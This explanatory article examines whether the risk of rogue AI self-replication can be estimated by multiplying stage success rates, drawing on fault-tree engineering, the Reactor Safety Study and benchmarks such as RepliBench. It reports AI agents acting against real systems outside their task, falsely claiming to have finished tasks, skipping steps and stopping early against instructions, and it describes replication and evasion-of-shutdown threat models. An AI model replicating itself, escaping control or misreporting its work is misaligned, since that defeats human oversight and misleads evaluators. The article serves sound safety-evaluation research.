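# Can the risk of rogue AI replication be estimated by multiplying stage probabilities?

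## Autonomous replication, its stages and the multiplication in question

Autonomous replication occurs when an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers and keeps them running without human help or control. The systems at issue are mostly agents built on large language models. Such an agent consists of the model's weights (a very large file of numbers produced by training) and a scaffold, or harness (a program that lets the model run commands and use tools). Anyone with both parts and a powerful enough computer can run the agent. Making a copy is therefore partly ordinary file copying, and most of the difficulty is in obtaining the weights, finding a computer that can run them, making the software work there and keeping the copy running.

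Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and non-profits often split autonomous replication into stages and test AI systems on each stage separately. Multiplying the success rates from these tests can greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance that a system completes the whole process.

### Where the idea comes from

The older name for autonomous replication is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, introduced the term in 2023 in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They called a system capable of ARA to the extent that it could do four things on its own: make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. Later writers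 use the term more loosely. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, write that ARA involves a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. This definition leaves out earning money and is close to the meaning of autonomous replication used here.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition any requirement that a system be able to steal its own weights from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the system could skip that step.

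They cared about the threshold because risk becomes hard to bound once a system crosses it. An evaluator can say something about what one agent might do in an afternoon on one machine, but it is much harder to say what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time, when they could spend resources on making more copies or training better successors. Stopping them would also be hard because, as Zhou and Freeman note, a replicator spread over many devices has no central point at which to switch it off. The damage could range from a nuisance, like a stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, according to *RepliBench*, a benchmark of separate part-tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

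According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), training, storing and running a large model takes so much computing that a current model would be easy to detect if it spread, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. That is plausible for the biggest models but less reassuring about small ones. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from replicating on cheap internet-connected household devices, though slowly, with their numbers doubling over days.

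AI companies have changed how much weight they give this ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, traces the changes. In its safety policy, Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Air and colleagues still list both companies among those that regard self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

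### The stages, and why evaluators test them apart

When the system has to break into the machines it spreads to, the process is commonly divided into four stages. Reconnaissance means finding out which other computers the system can reach and what is running on them. Exploitation means using a weakness in one of them to gain unauthorized access. Weight transfer means getting the model's weights, and the software that runs them, onto the new machine. Persistence means keeping the copy running there despite restarts and people's efforts to remove it.

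A component test covers all or part of one stage in isolation, usually from a starting point the evaluator has prepared. An end-to-end test requires the system to complete the whole process in one run. Evaluators have often run component tests, even though an end-to-end test seems the obvious way to find out whether a system can replicate.

For a long time, the end-to-end test would have produced almost nothing but failures. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents and gave them twelve tasks, nearly all of which they judged easier than ARA itself. The agents carried out many individual steps and often proposed sensible plans, but they finished only the easiest tasks. An evaluator learns very little from repeated failures on the whole process. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 1% chance of success per run would fail all of 20 full runs about 82% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance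 would do so about 99.8% of the time. The test can barely distinguish the two agents, though one is a hundred times likelier to succeed. Component tests show some progress long before the first complete success. Air and colleagues now report complete successes on deliberately easy targets.

Realistic tests are also hard to build. In September 2025, *SOCK*, which proposes its own benchmark, stated that there was still no standard benchmark that tested self-replication end to end, and that existing experiments often left out persistence and under-represented real constraints such as the cost of computing. AISI lists end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research, but considers them difficult because real systems are so complex.

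Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and rethought how it designs the tests before resuming most of the work. Although this was a cybersecurity test, a realistic replication test would involve the same trade-off between realism and safety.

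Scoring each stage separately also shows where an agent fails, which a single pass-or-fail result for the full run does not. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the strongest models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones, such as installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. This information would be useful to a developer deciding which safeguards matter most.

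Component tests don't show whether a model can combine the steps. Zhou and Freeman found that small models, those with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) or fewer, can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to put them together. For this sort of reason, AISI draws only a limited conclusion from its own component scores. If a model cannot do all the parts, it probably cannot replicate, at least on AISI's account of what replication takes, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do all the parts can carry out the whole process. Multiplying the scores is an attempt to go further and produce a number for the whole process.

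### The exact rule and the shortcut

Let A, B, C and D stand for success at reconnaissance, exploitation, weight transfer and persistence, and write P(A) for the probability of A. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. To find P(B given A) from a record of many runs, throw away every run in which reconnaissance failed and count how often exploitation succeeded in the runs that remain. In symbols, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Doing the same for the third and fourth stages gives the rule for the whole chain:

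P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

This equation is exact. It requires no assumptions about AI or computers and holds for any four events, provided the conditions in it can occur. Anyone who knows the four numbers on the right can validly multiply them.

The trouble is that evaluators seldom know those four numbers. What they are more likely to have is a separate success rate for each stage, and the natural thing to do with separate success rates is this:

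P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D)

The result is the product estimate, and the shortcut is valid when the stages are independent. Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). With four stages, each stage's chance must stay the same whatever combination of the others has succeeded, so checking the stages in pairs is not enough. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. All three happen together with probability 1/4, but multiplying their individual probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/8.

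If reconnaissance succeeds in 50 of 100 hypothetical runs and exploitation also succeeds in 50, both could succeed in anywhere from 0 to 50 runs, depending on how the two stages are related. If they are independent, both succeed in about 25 runs. If the successes fall in the same runs, perhaps because half the target machines are poorly maintained and easy at every stage, both succeed in 50. If the successes never coincide, the count is zero. The separate success rates are the same in all three cases, so an evaluator can't use them to determine which case is real.

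### One invented example and the questions it raises

Suppose a hypothetical system scores 50% on each of the four stages. Multiplying the scores gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%. A reader would need to settle several questions before finding that figure reassuring.

The estimate depends on which stages are included. Adding a fifth stage at 50% lowers it to about 3.1%, which is justified only if the system can't replicate without passing that stage. By adding unnecessary stages, an evaluator could make the estimate as low as they liked. The lists in use differ. AISI's has a heading for obtaining the money or computing power to run new copies, and a system that can pay for computers doesn't need to break into them.

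Each 50% could be the share of attempts at one task that succeed, or the share of different tasks that a system can complete at all. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. The chance of success on whatever device a replicator might come across could differ from that 89%, because some types are far more common than others. A success rate also depends on the starting point. For most of their tasks, Kinniment and colleagues gave the agents the account credentials they needed, so that a failure to open an account would not hide how they would do on later steps. A success rate from a prepared start like that is neither quite P(C) nor quite P(C given A and B), because an agent that had reached the same point unaided might have left things in a worse state.

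The 100 runs above show how far dependence between stages can shift the answer when there are two stages. With four stages at 50% each, the true probability of completing all four could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

The estimate depends on whether the system can retry a failed stage. If it gets a second, independent attempt at each of the four stages, each 50% chance of success becomes 75%, and the product rises about fivefold, from 6.25% to about 32%. A failed attempt will alert somebody in some places, preventing a second, but will go unnoticed in others.

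Even if the 6.25% figure is correct, it applies only when a system tries to replicate, so it does not by itself measure the risk.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People switch between three different numbers when they talk about the probability of autonomous replication. At best, multiplying the stage probabilities estimates one of them, the chance that a single attempt by a particular system in a particular setting gets through every stage. In the example, this estimate is 6.25%.

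The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 6.25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9375^10, or about 52%, so the chance of at least one success is about 48%. With a hundred attempts, it is over 99%. These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption, since a hundred attempts that all run into the same obstacle are closer to one attempt than to a hundred. Still, a small chance per attempt is weak evidence of safety when nobody knows how many attempts there will be.

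Most people care about the chance that a harmful event happens in the world over some period, such as a year. That chance depends on facts that tests of ability don't measure, including propensity, which is how likely a system is to attempt replication at all. Air and colleagues separate propensity from capability and measure only capability. Kinniment and colleagues overrode their agents' refusals because they wanted to know what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for mainly testing agents that had direct instructions to replicate. AISI reported in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models attempting replication spontaneously.

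The risk depends only partly on a model's own inclinations, because a person could release a replicating agent on purpose. It also depends on how many people want to do this and can get a capable model, how quickly anyone notices, and what the copies do once they are running. Two evaluators could agree on 6.25% and still disagree a thousandfold about the chance of harm next year, if one expects a handful of attempts on well-monitored machines and the other expects daily attempts on unmonitored ones.

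## Drawing up the list of stages with a fault tree

Before multiplying stage probabilities, someone has to decide what the stages are. Safety engineers have faced the same problem for decades, because they often need the probability of an accident that has never happened. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of smaller events. AISI used a modified fault tree to design RepliBench, and the problems engineers had with ordinary fault trees are a fair guide to what can go wrong with replication estimates.

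### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts with the unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards through whatever could directly cause it. Gates connect causes to effects. An event above an AND gate requires all the events directly below the gate, while an event above an OR gate requires only one of them. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way and stops at basic events, which are simple enough not to need further analysis.

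The analyst can work out the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. A cut set is a combination of basic events that brings about the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of those events would make the combination insufficient. *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis* (Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues, 2017) treats this step as a qualitative analysis that can find the sources of failure even when nobody knows how likely the basic events are.

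Suppose two pumps keep a cellar dry during storms, and one float switch turns both on when the water rises. The top event of the fault tree is a flooded cellar. It happens if the switch sticks or both pumps fail, so the tree has an OR gate at the top and, under it, an AND gate for the two pumps. The main pump fails if its motor breaks or the mains power goes out. The backup pump fails if its motor breaks or its battery is flat.

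| Basic event | Chance in one storm |
|---|---|
| Float switch sticks | 1% |
| Main pump's motor breaks | 2% |
| Mains power goes out | 5% |
| Backup pump's motor breaks | 4% |
| Backup pump's battery is flat | 10% |

This tree has five minimal cut sets: the stuck switch alone, and the four pairs that combine one fault in the main pump with one in the backup.

If we assume for now that the basic events are independent, we can calculate the probabilities of the events above them. At an OR gate, we multiply the probabilities that each event does not happen and subtract the result from 1. The main pump therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069, and the backup with probability 1 − 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.136. At an AND gate, we multiply the probabilities that the events do happen, so both pumps fail with probability 0.069 × 0.136 = 0.0094, or in 0.94% of storms. Including the switch at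 the top OR gate gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.9906 = 0.019, so the cellar floods in about 1.9% of storms.

When the probabilities are small, a quicker method is to multiply them within each cut set and add the results. Here that gives 1.98%, which is slightly too high because it counts some storms twice. The method also shows how much each cut set contributes. The switch accounts for about half of the risk, and a power cut combined with a flat battery accounts for another quarter. Even with correct arithmetic, an analyst who thought only about pumps and forgot the switch would put the risk at 0.94%, about half the right answer.

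In a fault tree for autonomous replication, the top event is a working copy that keeps running, and the "faults" are the AI system's successes. If every stage is necessary and there is only one way through each, the tree has the simplest possible shape, a single AND gate with the stages underneath, and multiplying their separate scores gives the product estimate. Multiplying the scores doesn't test whether replication actually has that shape.

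An ordinary fault tree also ignores the order of events. Engineers have developed dynamic fault trees for cases where order matters. Elderhalli and colleagues describe one of the extra gates, the priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. The stages of replication also mostly happen in order, since a system can't keep a copy running on a machine it has never reached. A plain AND gate shows that two stages must both succeed, but not that the later stage starts from the state the earlier one left behind.

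### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The most famous attempt to calculate the risk of a disaster this way is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It dealt mainly with the chance that a nuclear reactor's core would melt. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so there were no accidents to count. About sixty people led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT instead spent three years and some four million dollars calculating the chance. They used event trees, which run forwards from an initial failure such as a burst pipe, to find the paths that could end in a melted core, and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system was to fail. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and judged their probabilities uncertain by a factor of five either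 way.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and the regulator Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The commission later set up a review group that included critics of the study, defenders of it and people who had taken no side. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group judged fault trees sound and wanted the commission to use them more. It wrote that it made no sense to call the technique fundamentally flawed, "since it is just an implementation of logic". But the group could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, and it was certain that the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five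 the study gave. It declined to supply a better factor.

In one of their examples, the study team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, multiplying gives a chance of one in a trillion that all three would fail, but if all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did, the chance would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher, and that there was no good reason to prefer either kind of average.

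The commission then withdrew its support for the headline result. A page by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International quotes the commission as saying that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. On the industry's side, a contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12. It also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so people who disagreed about whether reactors were safer or more dangerous than estimated could agree that the study had understated its uncertainty.

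NASA's experience is a warning against giving up on numbers altogether. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (NASA, 2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Because of that result, NASA relied on qualitative risk analysis, and it began to take quantitative analysis seriously again only after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986.

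### What engineers want before they multiply

The reactor study was strongest where the team had good records of how often parts failed. For pumps, pipes and valves, they could use failure rates from other industries. Lewis and colleagues thought no one could have done better, though a valve's record in ordinary service may be a poor guide to how it behaves during a reactor accident. They advised against calculating absolute probabilities for any part of a plant without both enough data and a way to quantify the uncertainty. If either was missing, an analyst could still use the tree to map how an accident might unfold, or calculate bounds on the probabilities.

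Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement in principle. They noted that the final odds at a racetrack are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. But the people who set those odds have watched a great many races. Judgement is least trustworthy where there is no experience, and Lewis and colleagues gave the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel as an example from the study. Autonomous replication outside a laboratory looks more like the pressure vessel case. An evaluator may have hundreds of test runs for one stage and still have to guess how that stage would go on a well-defended network.

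How finely to divide the process also depends on the data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) in response to the review group's advice to use fault trees more widely. If the aim is to estimate a probability, the handbook recommends dividing the system down to the level at which failure data can be obtained. A tree with forty basic events and data for only six of them may look thorough, but it is mostly guesswork.

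The tree also has to be complete, or nearly so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study team admitted that there was no way to prove they had considered every accident sequence that mattered, but thought their systematic search made a serious omission unlikely. Lewis and colleagues called completeness in the mathematical sense "conceptually impossible", since a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths. An analyst can reasonably aim for some assurance that the omitted paths add little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were divided over whether the reactor study had achieved this. In the three years since its publication, nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple the estimated risk, which reassured some members. Others still suspected that something would turn up, and one, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the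 risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

A reactor is at least a fixed object with engineering drawings. A fault tree for autonomous replication would have to cover every computer an AI system might reach, run by people with different habits and defences, and the system's own abilities change with each new model. It is hard to see how anyone could show that such a tree omits only small contributions to the risk.

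Fault trees also treat each event as either happening or not happening. Lewis and colleagues objected that real valves sometimes only leak, and that fires vary in size. Similarly, a copied model can run too slowly to be useful, or run for a day and stop. Someone has to define what counts as success, and a stricter definition lowers the stage probability even if the AI system stays the same.

Finally, the analyst has to deal with dependence between the events at each AND gate. Engineers can easily overlook it when they copy and paste a component to represent a backup. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, warn against copying a component this way without first checking for a common cause that could disable both the original and the backup.

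### How AISI adapted the method in RepliBench

RepliBench, from 2025, has replication at the top of the tree and four capabilities underneath, all of which AISI considers necessary. A system must obtain the model's weights, by getting them out of a controlled environment. It must replicate onto new computers. It must obtain resources, meaning the money or computing power to run the copies. And it must persist, which covers keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods. AISI divided each capability further until it reached things it could test, and ended up with 20 families of tasks containing 86 tasks in all. (The opening of its announcement gives 65.)

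In one task family, the agent signs up for an account with a cloud provider, which involves simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to move a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. A third tests whether the agent can set up a copy of itself that can make another copy. AISI ran all the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and used simulated versions of outside services where it could.

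AISI tested seven models, and later models can do more. The best of the seven had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants. Models were good at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as using cloud providers' websites or making cryptocurrency payments. They struggled to build a lasting deployment from scratch or to get model weights past realistic defences, and all of them failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. AISI expected scores on that check to improve substantially, because image generation had got better since the tests.

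AISI published a separate score for each part and did not multiply them. Multiplying all 20 would have been a mistake, because it would treat every task family as a separate gate that a system must pass to replicate. At an invented 50% for each family, the product would be about one in a million. Some of the tasks look more like alternatives. For instance, a system that is paid in cryptocurrency may never need to pass a bank's identity check, in which case the two belong under an OR gate.

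AISI concludes that a model unable to do all the parts probably can't replicate. This conclusion is more reliable than an estimate made by multiplying stage probabilities, because it doesn't assume that the stages are independent. If a stage is necessary, the chance of completing the whole process can't exceed the chance of completing that stage. For example, a system with only a 2% chance of getting through persistence has at most a 2% chance of replicating, whatever its other scores are. This is why AISI offers the benchmark as evidence for inability-based safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried.

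Still, a low score sets an upper limit only if it reflects what the model can do. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, while others quietly skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious or ended a run early against instructions. Such failures are poor evidence of inability, because the same model might behave differently in another setting. The evaluator would need to read the transcripts of the failed runs, or find a way to get the model's best effort, before relying on the score.

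A model that passes every component test may still fail to replicate, because the parts of a system interact, as Vesely and colleagues stress throughout their handbook. For example, a model could pass a weight-transfer test on one machine set up by the evaluators and a persistence test on another, then fail because the machine it had broken into was too small to run the copy.

### Different analysts, different stages

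AISI's four capabilities are one list among several. The list from Kinniment and colleagues, for example, includes making money but not stealing the weights. METR, the evaluation group that grew out of their team at the Alignment Research Center, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. In its chain, a model gets out of its developer's control, acquires money and computing power, evades shutdown, and causes large-scale harm. AISI's tree stops well before that last stage.

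Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, consider a different sort of replicator, which would take over devices instead of renting or buying them and so would not need an income. It could carry its weights along as it spread, or download them again from a public site. Two of AISI's four headings become much narrower in this scenario. Weights that are already public don't have to be got out of a guarded laboratory, and "obtaining resources" becomes a matter of hacking computers, which is a different skill from signing up for a cloud account or passing an identity check.

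These lists are all valid because they answer different questions. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone. If the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the analyst can draw the system's boundary close to the telephone, but if there is static on the line, the boundary has to include much more of the network. Similarly, someone deciding how well to guard an unreleased model's weights needs to include theft in the tree, while someone worried about a small model that anyone can download doesn't.

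After settling the boundary, analysts still have choices to make inside it. Höfig and colleagues describe an industrial display that combines position data from two sources. The fault trees for losing all the data and for losing part of it differ by only one gate. For the partial loss, the engineers chose an ordinary OR gate over a more exact one because they preferred to assume the worst. In a second case, two methods produced logically identical trees for the same system, but one tree was much harder to follow.

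A longer list of stages need not give a different answer. In an invented example, a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at exploitation, and an analyst splits this stage into finding a weakness (80%) and using it once found (62.5%). The product is still 50%. The estimate goes wrong when the analyst scores each new stage without considering what the product should be. If both get a cautious-sounding 50%, the estimated chance of exploitation drops to 25%, even though the system is the same.

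### What a wrong list does to the product

Leaving out a necessary stage makes the product too high. Four stages at 50% give 6.25%, but if there is also a security check that the system gets past only one time in five, the right figure is 1.25%. Anthropic's simplified tests removed some security steps, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), so a complete success in those tests covers a shorter process than a replicator would face on a protected device. The size of this difference depends on how many real devices have those protections, and cheap household gadgets often have few.

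Including an unnecessary stage makes the product too low. If a model's weights are public, obtaining them is close to certain. Scoring that stage at 50% because the model did badly at stealing guarded weights would make the estimate about half what it should be. A stage can be necessary for some models but not others. AISI acknowledges this kind of limit when it says its conclusion holds "under the model we are considering", where "model" means the fault tree, not the AI.

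An overlooked route also makes the product too low, and it can cause a larger error than a single bad score. Suppose an analyst correctly finds a 6.25% chance of replication by breaking into computers but never considers that the system could rent them, which would work 20% of the time. The chance that at least one route works is then at least 20%, so the analyst's estimate was too low by a factor of more than three. The 6.25% was only a minimum, because further routes can only add to it. An overlooked route can also invalidate the upper limit set by a weak stage. A 2% score at breaking into computers limits the chance of replication to 2% only if every route involves breaking into computers.

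A list can have all of these faults at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Lewis and colleagues had much the same problem with the reactor study. They found sources of error in both directions and could not judge which were larger. One of their main reasons for thinking the study too pessimistic was that it ignored how well people adapt during an accident, which nobody knew how to quantify.

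In a replication attempt, both the AI system and the people defending their networks would adapt. Fault trees suit pumps and valves partly because broken parts don't adapt. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on a language model to differ from ordinary malware in this respect, since it could work out for itself how to use a device it had never encountered. An analyst can add a branch for every route anyone has thought of, but not for one the system comes up with during the attempt.

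## Scoring each stage from tests

An analyst with the right list of stages still needs a probability for each one, usually from test runs. Suppose an agent attempts a weight-transfer task 20 times, always from the same prepared starting point, and succeeds once. The analyst could justify several different scores from this record, and the choice between them can change the product estimate by a factor of thousands.

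### One attempt or ten

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators estimate it by dividing successes by runs, so one success in 20 runs gives 5%. They also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes the usual estimate, which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. Half of all groups of ten from those 20 runs contain the one success, so an evaluator could truthfully report either an estimated pass@1 of 5% or an estimated pass@10 of 50%.

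If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Solving this for a pass@10 of 50% gives a p of about 6.7%. (The 20 runs gave 5% because both estimates rest on a single success, and each is right only on average over many repeats of the evaluation.)

Multiplication makes the gap much wider. Four stages scored at 50% multiply to 6.25%, but if each 50% is a pass@10, each attempt has a 6.7% chance of success, and four of those multiply to about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. The 0.002% is the agent's chance of getting through all four stages with one attempt at each. The 6.25% is its chance if it can make up to ten attempts at every stage and never loses earlier progress. An evaluator who multiplies pass@10 scores is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the agent can retry in this way.

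On AISI's RepliBench, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of 20 task families. These were pass@10 scores, which count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model could reach 50% with a success rate of about 7% per attempt, if the tasks and attempts in a family were all alike.

Some stages require repeated success instead. For these, Milletarì and Kundu discuss pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of installing itself correctly on one machine would succeed on ten machines in a row about 0.1% of the time.

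The choice of k can also hide progress. Milletarì and Kundu compared versions of Qwen-3.8-27b with and without extra reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. In the banking tasks, the extra training raised average pass@1 from 48% to 62%. Across the whole benchmark, though, the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 and were almost indistinguishable on pass@20. An evaluator who tracked only pass@20 would have largely missed the improvement in first-try success.

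### Differences between tasks

A stage covers many possible tasks because the computers a replicator might encounter differ. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two tasks. The agent meets a hard task 75% of the time and succeeds at it 20% of the time. It meets an easy task 25% of the time and succeeds at it 80% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%.

That is the right figure for a task drawn at random from this mix, but wrong for either task alone. It also depends on the mix as much as on the agent. If the easy task came up 75% of the time, the same agent would average 65%. Evaluators rarely know what mix of machines a replicator would face, and they often choose test tasks because they are practical to build or cover a range of difficulty. Running the agent more often on the same tasks doesn't make those tasks more representative.

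Using an average success rate also makes the conversion between pass@1 and pass@k inaccurate. In the two-task example, an agent that makes ten attempts at whichever task it is given will fail all ten about 8% of the time, almost always on the hard task. The formula gives only 1.3% when it uses the 35% average.

Converting in the other direction, from pass@10 to a single-attempt success rate, is even less reliable. Suppose an evaluator knows only that the average pass@10 over a stage's tasks is 50%. If the tasks are all equally hard for the agent, its chance of success per attempt is 6.7%. If the agent always succeeds at half of them and never at the other half, its average chance per attempt is 50%, and retrying doesn't help. The true rate can be anywhere between these two, so for four such stages the product of the single-attempt rates could be anything from 0.002% to 6.25%, even if the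 stages are independent.

Adding more tasks doesn't fully solve this. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that pooled results from n runs per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any k larger than n, no matter how many tasks there are. With 16 runs per task, for example, an evaluator can hardly tell an impossible task from one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt. Given 1,000 attempts at the second kind of task, the agent would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

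Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem using public records in which Llama 3 models had attempted maths and programming problems 10,000 times each. They calculated the range of estimates that 16 runs per problem would allow for the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The highest estimate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming a particular spread of difficulty among the tasks, but the forecast then depends on that assumption.

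Evaluators can also make their error bars too small by counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated all 400 runs as separate tasks, and 7.3 when they accounted for there being only 20 tasks. RepliBench averages about four tasks per family, so even thousands of runs on those four would leave a lot of doubt about how the agent would do on a fifth.

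### What a record of failures shows

If all 20 weight-transfer runs had failed, the estimated pass@1 and pass@10 would both be zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error would also be zero, which makes the result look perfectly precise even though the true chance of success may not be zero. A zero at one stage also makes the product of all the stage estimates zero, however well the agent did at the other stages.

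When all n attempts fail, it is better to work out how high the true chance of success, p, could be without making that result surprising. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
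| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Unless there are only a few runs, the limit is close to three divided by the number of runs. If the true chance of success were above the limit, the agent would fail every run less than 5% of the time. Twenty straight failures don't rule out a 14% chance of success, but they are no reason to treat that limit as a best guess.

Ten runs per stage is therefore a weak test, because an agent that succeeds one time in four will still fail all ten about 6% of the time. If a 1% chance of success would matter to a safety decision, the evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row to argue that the chance is lower than that, and the argument covers only tasks like those in the test.

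### Scores that misstate what an agent can do

All of this arithmetic assumes that a failed run fairly reflects the agent's ability, which may not be true if the evaluator gave it poor instructions or tools. In its guidelines on elicitation, or getting a model's best performance out of it, METR (2024) advised evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best. They should also check that the model follows instructions, uses its tools in the right format and makes a reasonable attempt at the goal, at least as well as earlier models did. Otherwise an agent that could do the task might fail because it kept formatting its commands wrongly.

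Small improvements in elicitation compound over several stages. If a better scaffold raised the score at each of four stages from 50% to 70%, the product would rise from 6.25% to 24%.

An agent's score can also depend on its budget. Evaluators usually give every agent the same budget and report one score. METR (2026) considers this good enough when scores level off at a fairly low budget, but less useful when they keep rising as the agent spends more. A stage probability measured with a small budget may be much too low for an attacker with a large one.

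An evaluator also can't find a good set-up once and keep it for later models. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a security task in which the agent had to find a piece of information, complete some intermediate steps and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually finished the task when it found the information, but in many of its failed runs it never found it. The final results alone therefore made the model seem bad at using the information.

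Shao and colleagues then tested a hint meant to clear up the suspected confusion against an unhelpful message of the same length. The hint raised the share of runs in which the model found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered that share, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. A low score at a late stage can therefore reflect problems at an earlier one, and a hint that reveals one model's ability can hinder another model.

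An agent may also avoid the task. AISI saw models refuse to continue or stop early. Suppose a hypothetical agent succeeds in 4 of 20 runs, refuses or stops early in 6, and tries and fails in 10. Its score is 20% if the evaluator counts every run, and 29% if they drop the 6 it avoided. Multiplying each score over four such stages gives 0.16% and 0.67%. Dropping the avoided runs assumes that the agent would have done about as well in them as in the others, which is unknown. It might have succeeded in all 6, which would make its score 50%.

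If refusals count as failures, a stage's score reflects both ability and willingness. That may suit someone who wants to predict what this agent will do when asked. But if an analyst later multiplies the product of the stage scores by the agent's propensity to attempt replication, the estimate counts refusals twice. Such scores are also a poor guide to what a copy of the model would do if somebody trained it not to refuse.

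The false claims of success that AISI saw can inflate a score if the evaluator relies on the agent's own account. Checking the machine's final state avoids this error.

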